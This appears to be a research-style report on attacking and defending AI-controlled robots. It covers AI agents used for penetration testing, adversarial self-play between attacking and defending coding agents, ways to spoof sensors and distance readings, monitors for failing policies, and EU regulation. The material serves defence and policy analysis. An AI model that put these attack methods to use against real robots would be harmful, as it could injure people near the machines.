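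Only 255 of those records are specific to robots, so the 79 percent mostly describes other products. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws without logging in and without any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for just under half of the robot flaws (127), compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have undocumented fixes.

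A count like this measures what researchers have looked at and chosen to publish. A cheap robot attracts more researchers than an expensive one, and a maker that pays for reports will probably collect more entries than one that ignores them. An entry may concern a prototype or a product in thousands of homes. Some flaws never get an official number. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues found 38 flaws in three consumer robots and decided not to apply for numbers, because they think the numbering system does little to get flaws repaired. The people counting the flaws also have a commercial interest in the subject, since the security firm VicOne helped build the database and its researchers organise the community's hacking events, according to CTFtime.

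The figures can't be used to calculate how often robots are attacked, which would require both the number of incidents and the number of robots in use. Kiwibot's figures give such a rate for vandalism of its delivery robots, but no comparable figures exist for break-ins to robots' computers and networks. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, September 2025) quotes an earlier survey that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. This is only partly reassuring, because few humanoids were in use then and an owner might not notice if a robot was only leaking video.

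On 1 October 2026, EPSS, a statistical model, estimated a 0.4 percent chance that someone would exploit the Go2 flaw within 30 days. Attacks on a robot's local network are hard to observe from outside, so the model probably has little relevant data.

### AI tools and the skill an attacker needs

For their study of consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues gave an AI agent only the name of each product. Human operators guided the agent and stepped in for safety when tests reached the makers' servers. The agent helped find 9 flaws in the Hookii mower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. This took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

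These times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison, and the researchers' company develops the agent. They report that an outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, which suggests it was an easy target. Two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws were found by reading the code, without a working attack. Because experts supervised the work, the study is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that a beginner could do the same.

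Azdoufal's case is better evidence of how much skill an attacker needs. He was using AI to build an app for steering his vacuum cleaner with a games controller, and gained access to about 6,700 vacuum cleaners. He reported the problem to DJI, which later paid a researcher $30,000. Nobody knows how far he would have got without AI, and the server's poor access controls were much of the reason he got in.

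In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026) also automated the search for flaws, using a team of language-model agents to test robots that run ROS. The agents share a map of the network, the flaws found and the attacks already tried. Modern Robotics also reports that Anthropic's Claude models, pointed at existing software without hints, found 11 of 21 known bugs. Robot makers can use such tools before they sell a product, and they have the source code, which outsiders usually lack.

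Most of the mistakes are old. In 2017 the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers, including network services without logins, unencrypted communication and unsigned updates. Its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports the same types of flaws in the three consumer robots. IOActive sells security assessments, but the 2026 findings support its point that obscurity protected these machines more than their design did.

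### What the cases require of a robot

A robot should act on a command only after checking who sent it and whether that person may control this particular robot. The Vision 60 did not check who sent a command. Unitree's cloud verified that users were customers but did not check which robot belonged to them. ROS 2 includes tools for authentication and access control, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often skip them because they are laborious to set up. Manufacturers should therefore turn these tools on before the robot leaves the factory.

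Updates need a digital signature. The exoskeleton used only a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. Encryption is not enough either if attackers can get the key. Unitree's updates had this problem in February 2026, when NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warned that someone could alter the files and the robots would still accept them as genuine. There was no publicly documented way to install such a file without the owner's knowledge. The maker signs an update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot holds only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The signature should also cover the policy's weights, so that the network on the robot is the one that passed the tests.

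Motor control should run on a separate processor whose software the main computer cannot rewrite. That processor can limit torque and speed even after an intruder has taken over the camera, the speech program and the policy. An intruder who controls the main computer would also control any safety filter running on it, however well that filter withstands adversarial inputs. The operator also needs a stop button that does not depend on the network, because an attacker on the Vision 60's network could lock the operator out. Neither measure prevents an intruder from walking the robot into someone at a permitted speed, and a legged robot collapses if the stop button cuts its power.

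Each robot needs its own key, and the server needs to restrict what each key can do. If 267 mowers share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one mower can reach them all. With separate, restricted keys, the attacker has to repeat the work for every mower. Shark gave every vacuum its own certificate, but the permissions were so broad that one vacuum could still command another.

Finally, makers need a way to receive reports of security flaws and deliver fixes, and some laws are beginning to require this. Hypershell told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Unitree paid Laflamme for his G1 findings and closed the cloud flaw within about two months of his report. Universal Robots, which makes factory arms, coordinated with CISA to disclose a critical flaw in its controller software and published a patch. CISA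 knew of no attacks using the flaw. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the patch protects a robot only after someone installs it. Until then, the factory has to keep other computers on its network from reaching the controller.

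## Safety limits enforced outside the policy

Better training makes a policy harder to attack, but nobody can show that it has no weaknesses left. Developers therefore add protection that still works when the policy fails. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing. A safety filter changes or blocks a command that would break a stated limit. Hardware limits cap force, speed and power, whatever the main computer commands.

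| Layer | What has to be right for it to work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The policy's outputs and the camera images it reads | Steady, confident mistakes |
| Safety filter | The position estimate, the model of how the robot moves, and the computer running the filter | Dangers that nobody wrote down as a limit |
| Hardware limits | The motor's own sensors, its processor and the wiring | Harm within the limits, including falls |

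### Detecting a failing policy

A runtime monitor checks the robot's behavior while it moves, whereas the PROTEA plan checker checks a written plan beforehand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a runtime monitor for policies that control how robots handle objects. Sentinel has two detectors because such a policy may act erratically or smoothly carry out the wrong action.

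The detector for erratic behaviour uses the way these policies plan. The policy produces a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may well hit it. A single pair of plans is poor evidence, though, because the policy picks at random among several good movements. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures how far the whole set has shifted:

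score = sum, over the run so far, of the distances between successive sets of plans

The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold so that about 95 percent of a group of successful runs stayed below it. This limits false alarms as long as conditions stay similar to those runs, but it does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

To catch mistakes that a robot makes without moving erratically, a vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to notice that a robot is stuck.

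In simulated box closing, the first detector classified 96 percent of runs correctly. It caught only 44 percent of failures in tests where most failures were mistakes made without erratic movement. Adding the vision-language model raised the share of failures caught to 93 percent, but it also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percent.

Agia also tested Sentinel on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair. The first detector caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm, and the warning came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. A system that misses a quarter of all failures could still catch ten out of ten by chance. The threshold came from only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below one in eleven.

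Sentinel detects failures only as they happen. To give earlier warnings, *ActProbe* (2026) uses a small network that estimates the chance of failure at each step from the policy's planned actions. The network raised alarms before failures were visible and also predicted failures in real picking tasks it had not been trained on.

The failures in Agia's tests came from objects with unusual sizes or positions, not from an attacker. A patch that makes an arm hold still, like the one Han and colleagues designed, would produce very consistent plans, so the first detector would probably miss it. A monitor that reads only the policy's outputs cannot detect an intruder who replaces the commands after they leave the policy.

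### A speed cap that depends on distance

Safety filters often use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a region if it never moves outwards at the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames and Xu, 2016) turned the idea into a rule that a controller can apply in real time.

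To keep a robot away from a person, let

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The robot is safe while h is at least zero. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The distance may shrink quickly while the person is far away, but only slowly near the minimum. If the person stands still and the robot moves straight towards them at speed v, then h changes at a rate of −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α × h, or

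v ≤ α × h

Suppose the robot measures a distance of 1.5 metres, the minimum is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. Then the margin h is 1 metre and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre a second. At a distance of 1 metre the speed cap is 0.5 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. A robot that always approaches at the cap has 0.37 metres of margin left after one second and 0.05 metres after three, and in theory the margin never reaches zero.

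The filter changes each command from the policy to the closest permitted one. If the limit is 1 metre a second, it leaves a command of 0.6 unchanged and reduces a command of 1.8 to 1. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so the robot can still step sideways at full speed.

The calculation assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same condition requires the robot to back away at 0.6 metres per second. The calculation also assumes that the robot can brake as fast as the cap falls. With α at 1 per second, the robot must initially slow at 1 metre per second squared. With α at 4 per second, the cap would start at 4 metres per second and the robot would have to brake at 16 metres per second squared, which would normally make its feet slip.

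### When the distance is wrong

A false reading of 2.5 metres raises h to 2 metres and the cap to 2 metres a second, although the person is still 1.5 metres away. If the readings stay one metre too high and the robot moves at the cap, its true distance from the person falls below the minimum after 0.7 seconds. The robot hits the person after 1.4 seconds, still moving at 0.5 metres a second. The filter's condition holds throughout because it depends on the measured distance, which is still 1 metre at contact.

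Ordinary errors can cause the same problem. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) had a Unitree Go2 robot walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 percent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It collided in three of ten trials when it used a standard filter, but never when the filter used a learned safety margin.

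Ten trials each are too few to rule out chance, but the new filter also did better in simulation. In 1,000 simulated drone flights with large position errors, 17.7 percent became unsafe with the standard filter, and none did with the new one.

The researchers gave the new filter a limit on the possible error that covered both the drift and the sideways shift. A simple version for the worked example is to subtract the largest expected error from h. Allowing for an error of 0.4 metres lowers the speed cap at a correct reading of 1.5 metres from 1 metre a second to 0.6. Covering the false reading of 2.5 metres would require an allowance of 1 metre, and the robot could then not approach at all at a correct reading of 1.5 metres. An attacker could also falsify the reading by more than a metre.

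The attacker could instead report a person who isn't there. A false reading of 0.5 metres reduces the approach speed to zero, much as traffic cones stopped driverless cars in San Francisco. Filters can also get a robot stuck without an attacker. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can make a robot circle endlessly or stop before reaching its goal. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also from lifting the bag.

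### Switching to a simpler controller

A filter can only choose a safe command if one exists, and a robot that is already moving too fast may have none left. One solution is a backup controller simple enough that engineers can prove it keeps the robot safe within some region.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built such a system for a two-wheeled Segway that has to balance. The filter calculated 250 times a second what would happen over the next second if the backup controller took over immediately. It left the main controller in charge as long as the Segway would stay within its limits throughout that second and end up in the region where the backup was known to work. The filter did not need any information about how the main controller worked, so the main controller could have been a neural network.

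The researchers drove the Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line it must not cross. Its estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the real Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds because the camera-based estimate was wrong. When they allowed for errors of up to 0.4 metres, the Segway stayed behind the line. A backup controller's proof therefore depends on the position estimate, just as the speed cap does.

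This model describes the Segway with four numbers: its position, speed, lean and rate of lean. Engineers have no comparable proof for a walking Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, so its backup is often another learned policy.

### Emergency stops for robots that balance

An emergency stop brings an ordinary factory machine to rest by cutting its power, but cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". The humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires power, working sensors and a working balance policy.

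A small work cell built for a G1 humanoid uses standard safety equipment. A light curtain detects anyone who enters, and a safety-rated controller sends the robot a wireless stop command. In a conventional Siemens system, two switches then cut the power, and the chance that this part fails dangerously is about 1.5 in a billion per hour. In the humanoid cell, the balance policy replaces those switches, and nobody has an equivalent figure for it.

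The worst-case time from detection to standstill was about 1.1 seconds, assuming a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. The robot's own stop took up to one second of this, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stop. In 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 1.8 metres, more than the cell's shorter side of 1.5 metres. With the longest wireless delay the system tolerates, 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

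Ding and colleagues also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in about one stop in five. The program that receives the stop command runs on the G1's ordinary computer, so an intruder with full rights there could probably make the robot ignore the command.

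Whether a robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict this for a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor. In most of the dangerous stops in their simulations, the robot stayed upright with its feet in place, but its arms hit something on the way to their resting position. In a test based on five recorded runs of the real robot, the network identified 94.1 percent of the states in which stopping was unsafe, but only 70 percent of those in which it was safe.

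With a stricter setting in simulation, it recognised over 99 percent of the unsafe states. Sun and colleagues argue that this meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. The later Siemens paper, which shares three authors with theirs, takes the more cautious view that a prediction learned from data does not by itself provide the evidence required for certification. The cautious view is more convincing because accuracy on sampled states does not account for faults in the computer, the sensors or the balance policy.

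*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for when the robot cannot stop upright. The system makes two separate predictions of whether an upright stop will succeed. If both are favourable for five control cycles in a row, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise, its joints switch to damping, which resists movement and softens the fall.

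The stopping policy brought a simulated G1 to a safe halt in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts that started from poses and speeds taken from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94 percent of the time at speeds below 2 metres a second, but less often between 2 and 3 metres a second. In a separate test, the system wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have ended in a fall. It also rejected about 10 percent of the stops that would have succeeded, so some robots would fall when they could have stayed up.

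On a physical G1, the researchers triggered the stop 30 times during each of five movements. The robot failed one to three times on each of the three easiest movements and 28 times on the hardest. For the second-hardest, the paper reports one failure in 30 in one place and a 50 percent failure rate in another. The researchers had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the system's own predictions. The trial therefore shows that the predictions behave similarly on the real robot, but it does not independently check whether they are right.

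Someone who can trigger the stop can also choose the worst moment for it, and one of the flaws in the Vision 60 robot gave an intruder this ability. Stop commands therefore need the same authentication as movement commands, at least when they arrive over a network.

### What a limit in the motors can prevent

A separate motor processor has no data on where people are, so it has to apply the same torque and speed caps everywhere, but a false distance reading cannot change those caps. In the worked example, a fixed limit of 1 metre a second would have made the false reading of 2.5 metres much less dangerous. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a 35-kilogram humanoid carries 17.5 joules at 1 metre a second and 70 joules at 2 metres a second.

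A fall is harder to limit. If the same robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, roughly the robot's kinetic energy at 3 metres a second. Lower torque limits may even cause more falls, because a robot needs strong, fast leg movements to catch itself. Keeping people out of the area where the robot could land is more reliable.

### Coding agents that attacked and defended robots

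In October 2026, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues at the truck maker Isuzu's American technical centre tested how well defensive software works when attackers adapt to it. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, they had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend two simulated robots: a car running the open-source driving system Autoware, and a Unitree G1.

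In each of eight rounds, five attacking agents wrote one program each, and one defending agent wrote a single defence against all five. The programs then ran unchanged and without help from a language model. Afterwards each side received the results and the opponents' code, and used them to write the next version.

The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. It reached the goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. In the second round, all five attacks stopped it from arriving in time, using tricks such as false obstacles and speed limits of zero. The defender then wrote a program that took direct control of the car, and the car won all five matches in the third round. The program was designed to switch itself off if another program was already sending steering, throttle or brake commands. In the fourth round, an attacker sent them deliberately, which made the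 program switch off, and the car crashed.

The humanoid had to walk three metres on flat ground. When it wasn't attacked, it always succeeded, whether or not the defence was running. Of 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended robot. Benaharon and colleagues ran each of those 30 attacks three times against the defended robot, which reached the goal in 11 of the 90 runs.

The other ten attacks had failed against the undefended robot, but with the defence running, the robot reached the goal in only 14 of 30 runs. The attackers had seen earlier versions of the defence, so some of these attacks may have worked by triggering it. Chance may also have contributed, because each attack was tried only once on the undefended robot.

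Many of the humanoid's defences were limits on which sensor readings to accept. The first limit rejected tilt readings above 20 degrees, but the robot still fell because smaller false readings got through. After the defender lowered the limit to about 13 degrees, the robot reached the goal in two of three runs against that attack. Later attackers kept other false signals just below the new limits. Even 13 degrees is loose, since errors of 3 degrees combined with badly timed commands unbalanced the real ANYmal. But a much lower limit would reject true readings whenever the robot leaned.

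The study covers only one eight-round run for each robot, so another run might have gone quite differently. The tasks were very simple and entirely in simulation. The defender had to write one program to protect against five specialists, in sessions of 40 minutes for the car and an hour for the humanoid. The attackers started with access to the middleware, so the results don't show how hard it is to break in. Authenticated messages might have blocked many of these attacks, but the experiment did not test them.

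## What laws and standards require

From January 2027, European law will require robot makers to guard against deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers the risk of a machine injuring someone, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products that contain software, and the AI Act covers artificial intelligence in uses that the law classes as high-risk. Voluntary technical standards fill in the detail. If a manufacturer follows a standard on the EU's official list, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

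| Duty | Applies from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | In force |
| Protect machines against tampering and attack (Machinery Regulation) | 20 January 2027 | Not postponed |
| Secure design, security updates and most other duties (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 | Not postponed |
| Special requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Postponed by a year, and moved from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation |

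Manufacturers wanted more time for the second of these. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), trade associations argued that the requirements were unclear, that the standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to prove compliance twice. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposed any delay. The European Commission told its advisers in April that it did not expect to support a delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

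### Tampering, attacks and machines that learn

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Two of its safety requirements concern attackers.

Requirement 1.1.9 covers "protection against corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate damage to software or data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data on which safety depends, and the machine must record evidence of changes to its software. Under requirement 1.2.1, control systems must withstand outside influences, including malicious acts that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The machine must also log safety software uploaded after the sale, with each version traceable for five years.

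A control page that anyone can open without logging in clearly falls under these rules. It is harder to say whether a weakness in the learned policy does. A manufacturer could argue that nobody would reasonably foresee an attacker who times false tilt readings to a robot's steps. This argument gets weaker with every attack researchers publish, but no court has ruled on it because the Regulation does not apply yet.

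The Regulation has further rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need this assessment, and most of the others are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts.

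The Regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour" (Cristal Standards, 2025), and it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that developers trained by machine learning and then froze. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council (2023) exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. This exemption seems to fit a frozen policy, which can no longer learn. But nobody programmed the policy's behaviour in the ordinary sense, and two of the preamble's reasons for requiring outside assessment, opacity and dependence on data, apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning. An editorial group is drafting a guide to the Regulation with a part on AI, but the guide will not be binding.

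### Article 15 of the AI Act

Of these provisions, Article 15 of the AI Act deals most directly with attacks on a learned model. It requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout its life. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, both of which can introduce backdoors, and against inputs designed to make the model err, such as adversarial patches. Under Article 9, developers must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand.

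Neither article applies directly to machinery any more. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where only a few general articles apply. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to eighteen months after January 2027, robots will therefore have a general duty to withstand foreseeable attacks, but there may be no specific rule on poisoned data or adversarial inputs.

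Even then, the new requirements will cover only high-risk systems. AI in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the law requires an outside assessment. Under the July amendments, safety components include those whose failure endangers people. A walking policy could easily qualify, since a robot may fall on someone. But a humanoid will often need an outside assessment only if it contains a self-evolving safety system. Whether a notified body examines the policy and whether the rules on adversarial inputs apply to it may therefore both depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined.

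### Reporting and patching

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single online platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Manufacturers have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send the main notification, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

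"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on someone's system without permission. Researchers testing their own machines carried out most published break-ins to robots, and a flaw exploited only in that way would not trigger the duty, however serious it was. It is also unclear whether a weakness in a policy counts as a vulnerability. The Act's definition covers any flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This arguably includes a weakness that lets a computer-designed patch mislead a robot's camera, but probably not one that is exploited with a well-timed shove.

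From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product in the EU with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also test its security regularly, publish a contact address for reports of flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that refuses to accept vulnerability reports, as one maker of powered exoskeletons did, would then be breaking the law. These duties apply only to products that reach the market from that date or are substantially modified after it.

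### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the work cell around it. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety. It also incorporated an earlier specification that limits how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of the human body. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) put the new edition on the official list on 7 September 2026, but that list was made under the 2006 directive and lapses with it on 20 January 2027. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 older standards for relisting under the Regulation, and plans to attach restrictions to any that do not cover new requirements such as those on AI.

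IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It grades protection by the kind of attacker a system should resist, from someone who causes a breach by accident (level 1) to a skilled group with extensive resources (level 4). One part sets rules for product development and requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The testers can change their approach as they learn, so this comes close to a trial against an adaptive adversary. But the standard was written for control software and networks, and testers could follow it without trying to make a robot with a learned walking policy fall.

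A new European standard, EN 50742, is meant to show manufacturers how to meet the Regulation's requirements on corruption. It was in its final vote in early October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The manufacturer first identifies the parts that safety depends on, then compares what an attacker could do with the effort an attack would take. It then gives each safety function a security level from 0, for a completely isolated network, to 3, where an attack is highly likely. Manufacturers can use IEC 62443 instead.

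EN 50742 should help with stolen passwords, forged commands and tampered updates. It would help much less with weaknesses in the learned policy, because its scope excludes the safety of control systems (CENELEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). The standard requires a machine to enter a safe state when it detects tampering with safety data. For a packaging machine, one of the standard's worked examples, that can mean switching off. A humanoid, however, would have to keep balancing, using a computer that an intruder may control.

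ISO 10218 does not solve this problem either, because it covers robot arms that are fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. Since 2025, ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It is still in development, so a manufacturer can't use it to show that its humanoid is safe.

### A humanoid sold to a European factory

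Suppose a manufacturer outside the EU sells a humanoid to a German factory in March 2027. The robot carries boxes from a shelf to a conveyor. Its walking policy was trained in simulation and then frozen, and the manufacturer sends updates over the internet.

Had the robot reached the EU market before 20 January, it would have had to comply with the 2006 directive, as Baker McKenzie (2025) explain. In March the Regulation applies, even if the manufacturer sold identical robots the year before. Each company involved has something different to show:

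- The manufacturer assesses the risks, including those from malicious acts and planned software updates. It writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
- The importer makes sure that the assessment took place, that the robot has its CE mark and that the authorities can inspect the documentation.
- The company that builds the work cell assesses how the robot, the conveyor and the safety equipment affect one another.

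Industrial robots are not on the list of machines that need an outside assessment, so the manufacturer can normally assess its own robot. A humanoid's walking policy may change that. Walking is part of the robot's normal work, not a protective measure, but a humanoid also relies on its balance policy during an emergency stop, as in the Siemens test cell. If keeping the robot upright during a stop protects people, the policy performs a safety function. Whether a notified body must assess it then depends on whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving. A cautious manufacturer would ask for the assessment anyway, because a later ruling that it was required could affect every robot already sold.

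The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to report exploited vulnerabilities from the day of the sale. But it does not require security patches for this robot, because the robot reaches the market nine months before the Act's remaining duties apply. The factory should therefore put a support period in the purchase contract.

The legal requirements after a software update depend on who makes the change and what it does. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The risk must also be large enough to require new guards, changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

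If the manufacturer sends out a new walking policy that it had planned for, the change does not meet the first criterion and needs no new CE mark. The original risk assessment should already have covered it. But a manufacturer can hardly assess the specific weaknesses of a network it has not yet trained. At best it can commit to a procedure, such as repeating every safety test and training a new attacker against each version before release. The Regulation does not explicitly require either step.

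Suppose the factory itself retrains the policy so that the robot can carry 15 kilograms instead of 5. A fall could then do more damage, so the factory needs a wider barrier. The change meets all three tests, so the factory takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must repeat the conformity assessment, though it need not retest equipment that the change does not affect. If the same retraining had required no new protection, it would not count as substantial, even if it had introduced a weakness that nobody had looked for.

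### Restrictions based on origin, and Chinese standards

The EU applies the same safety rules to robots wherever they were made, while the United States has begun to restrict some machines by country of origin. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars companies linked to China or Russia from supplying automated-driving software for new passenger cars, starting with model year 2027. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, with some later exemptions. The Commerce Department also opened an investigation in September 2025 into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs or other import limits.

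Restrictions based on country of origin address a danger that product tests can't rule out. A robot may have no known flaws when it arrives, but a government could later order the manufacturer to misuse its update channel. Country of origin is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, though. The Vision 60, with its unprotected control page, is American. For industrial robots, American companies can voluntarily follow a national version of ISO 10218.

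China is building a separate set of standards for humanoid robots. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework in six parts, which cover everything from components and computing to complete robots and end with safety and ethics. The framework mainly lists the standards to be written. Whether each one is legally binding will depend on its type, because national standards marked GB are compulsory while those marked GB/T are recommendations.

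### Trials against an adversary that adapts

| Text | What it asks for on attacks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious acts | None |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (to be reflected in the machinery rules) | Measures against poisoned data and adversarial inputs | Thresholds that the developer chooses |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Regular security tests | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale |
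| EN 50742 (final draft) | An analysis of threats | A security level for each safety function |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Cybersecurity where it affects safety | None for attacks on a policy |
| IEC 62443 | Penetration testing during development | None for attacks on a policy |

None of these rules requires manufacturers to train an adversary against a robot's policy or sets a maximum failure rate under attack. A manufacturer could therefore comply by testing with random pushes, even though these never toppled the simulated ANYmal robot that a learned adversary toppled every time.

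EU law does require adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to carry it out and document it. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A neural network that controls a robot's walking is far too small to qualify, although it can do more direct physical harm.

### General duties or specified tests

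The main argument for general duties is that attacks change quickly. KataGo's developers trained it against a known attack, and a new attacker then beat it with a variation. If a legal test covered only one attack, manufacturers would tune their robots to pass it, and a variation could still succeed. Standards also take years to write, and a push limit that suits a 35-kilogram humanoid would not suit a window-cleaning robot. Under a general duty, the manufacturer has to keep up with new attacks. Cost also matters, because about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Parliament and Council.

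However, general duties are hard to enforce. If the law requires "appropriate" robustness and the manufacturer chooses the test, two robots with the same CE mark may differ greatly in how easily someone can make them fall. A buyer can't compare them, and an inspector has no figure to check. Specified tests would also protect careful manufacturers from competitors who skip the work. ISO 10218 already limits the force of contact with a human body, and engineers design to those limits.

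The law could avoid much of this conflict by specifying the test procedure but not the attacks. Testers who had not trained the policy would receive a frozen copy of it, a published limit on forces and sensor errors, and a set computing budget. They would train a new attacker against each major version, and the manufacturer would have to publish the failure rate. If the robot survived 300 attacks in a row, its failure rate against that attacker would probably be below 1 percent. A better attacker might still succeed, so the regulator would have to raise the budget as attacks improved. The manufacturer would also have to trust the testers with its policy. Penetration testing under IEC 62443 is already similar, since the standard requires testers to attack the product without giving them a fixed list of attacks.
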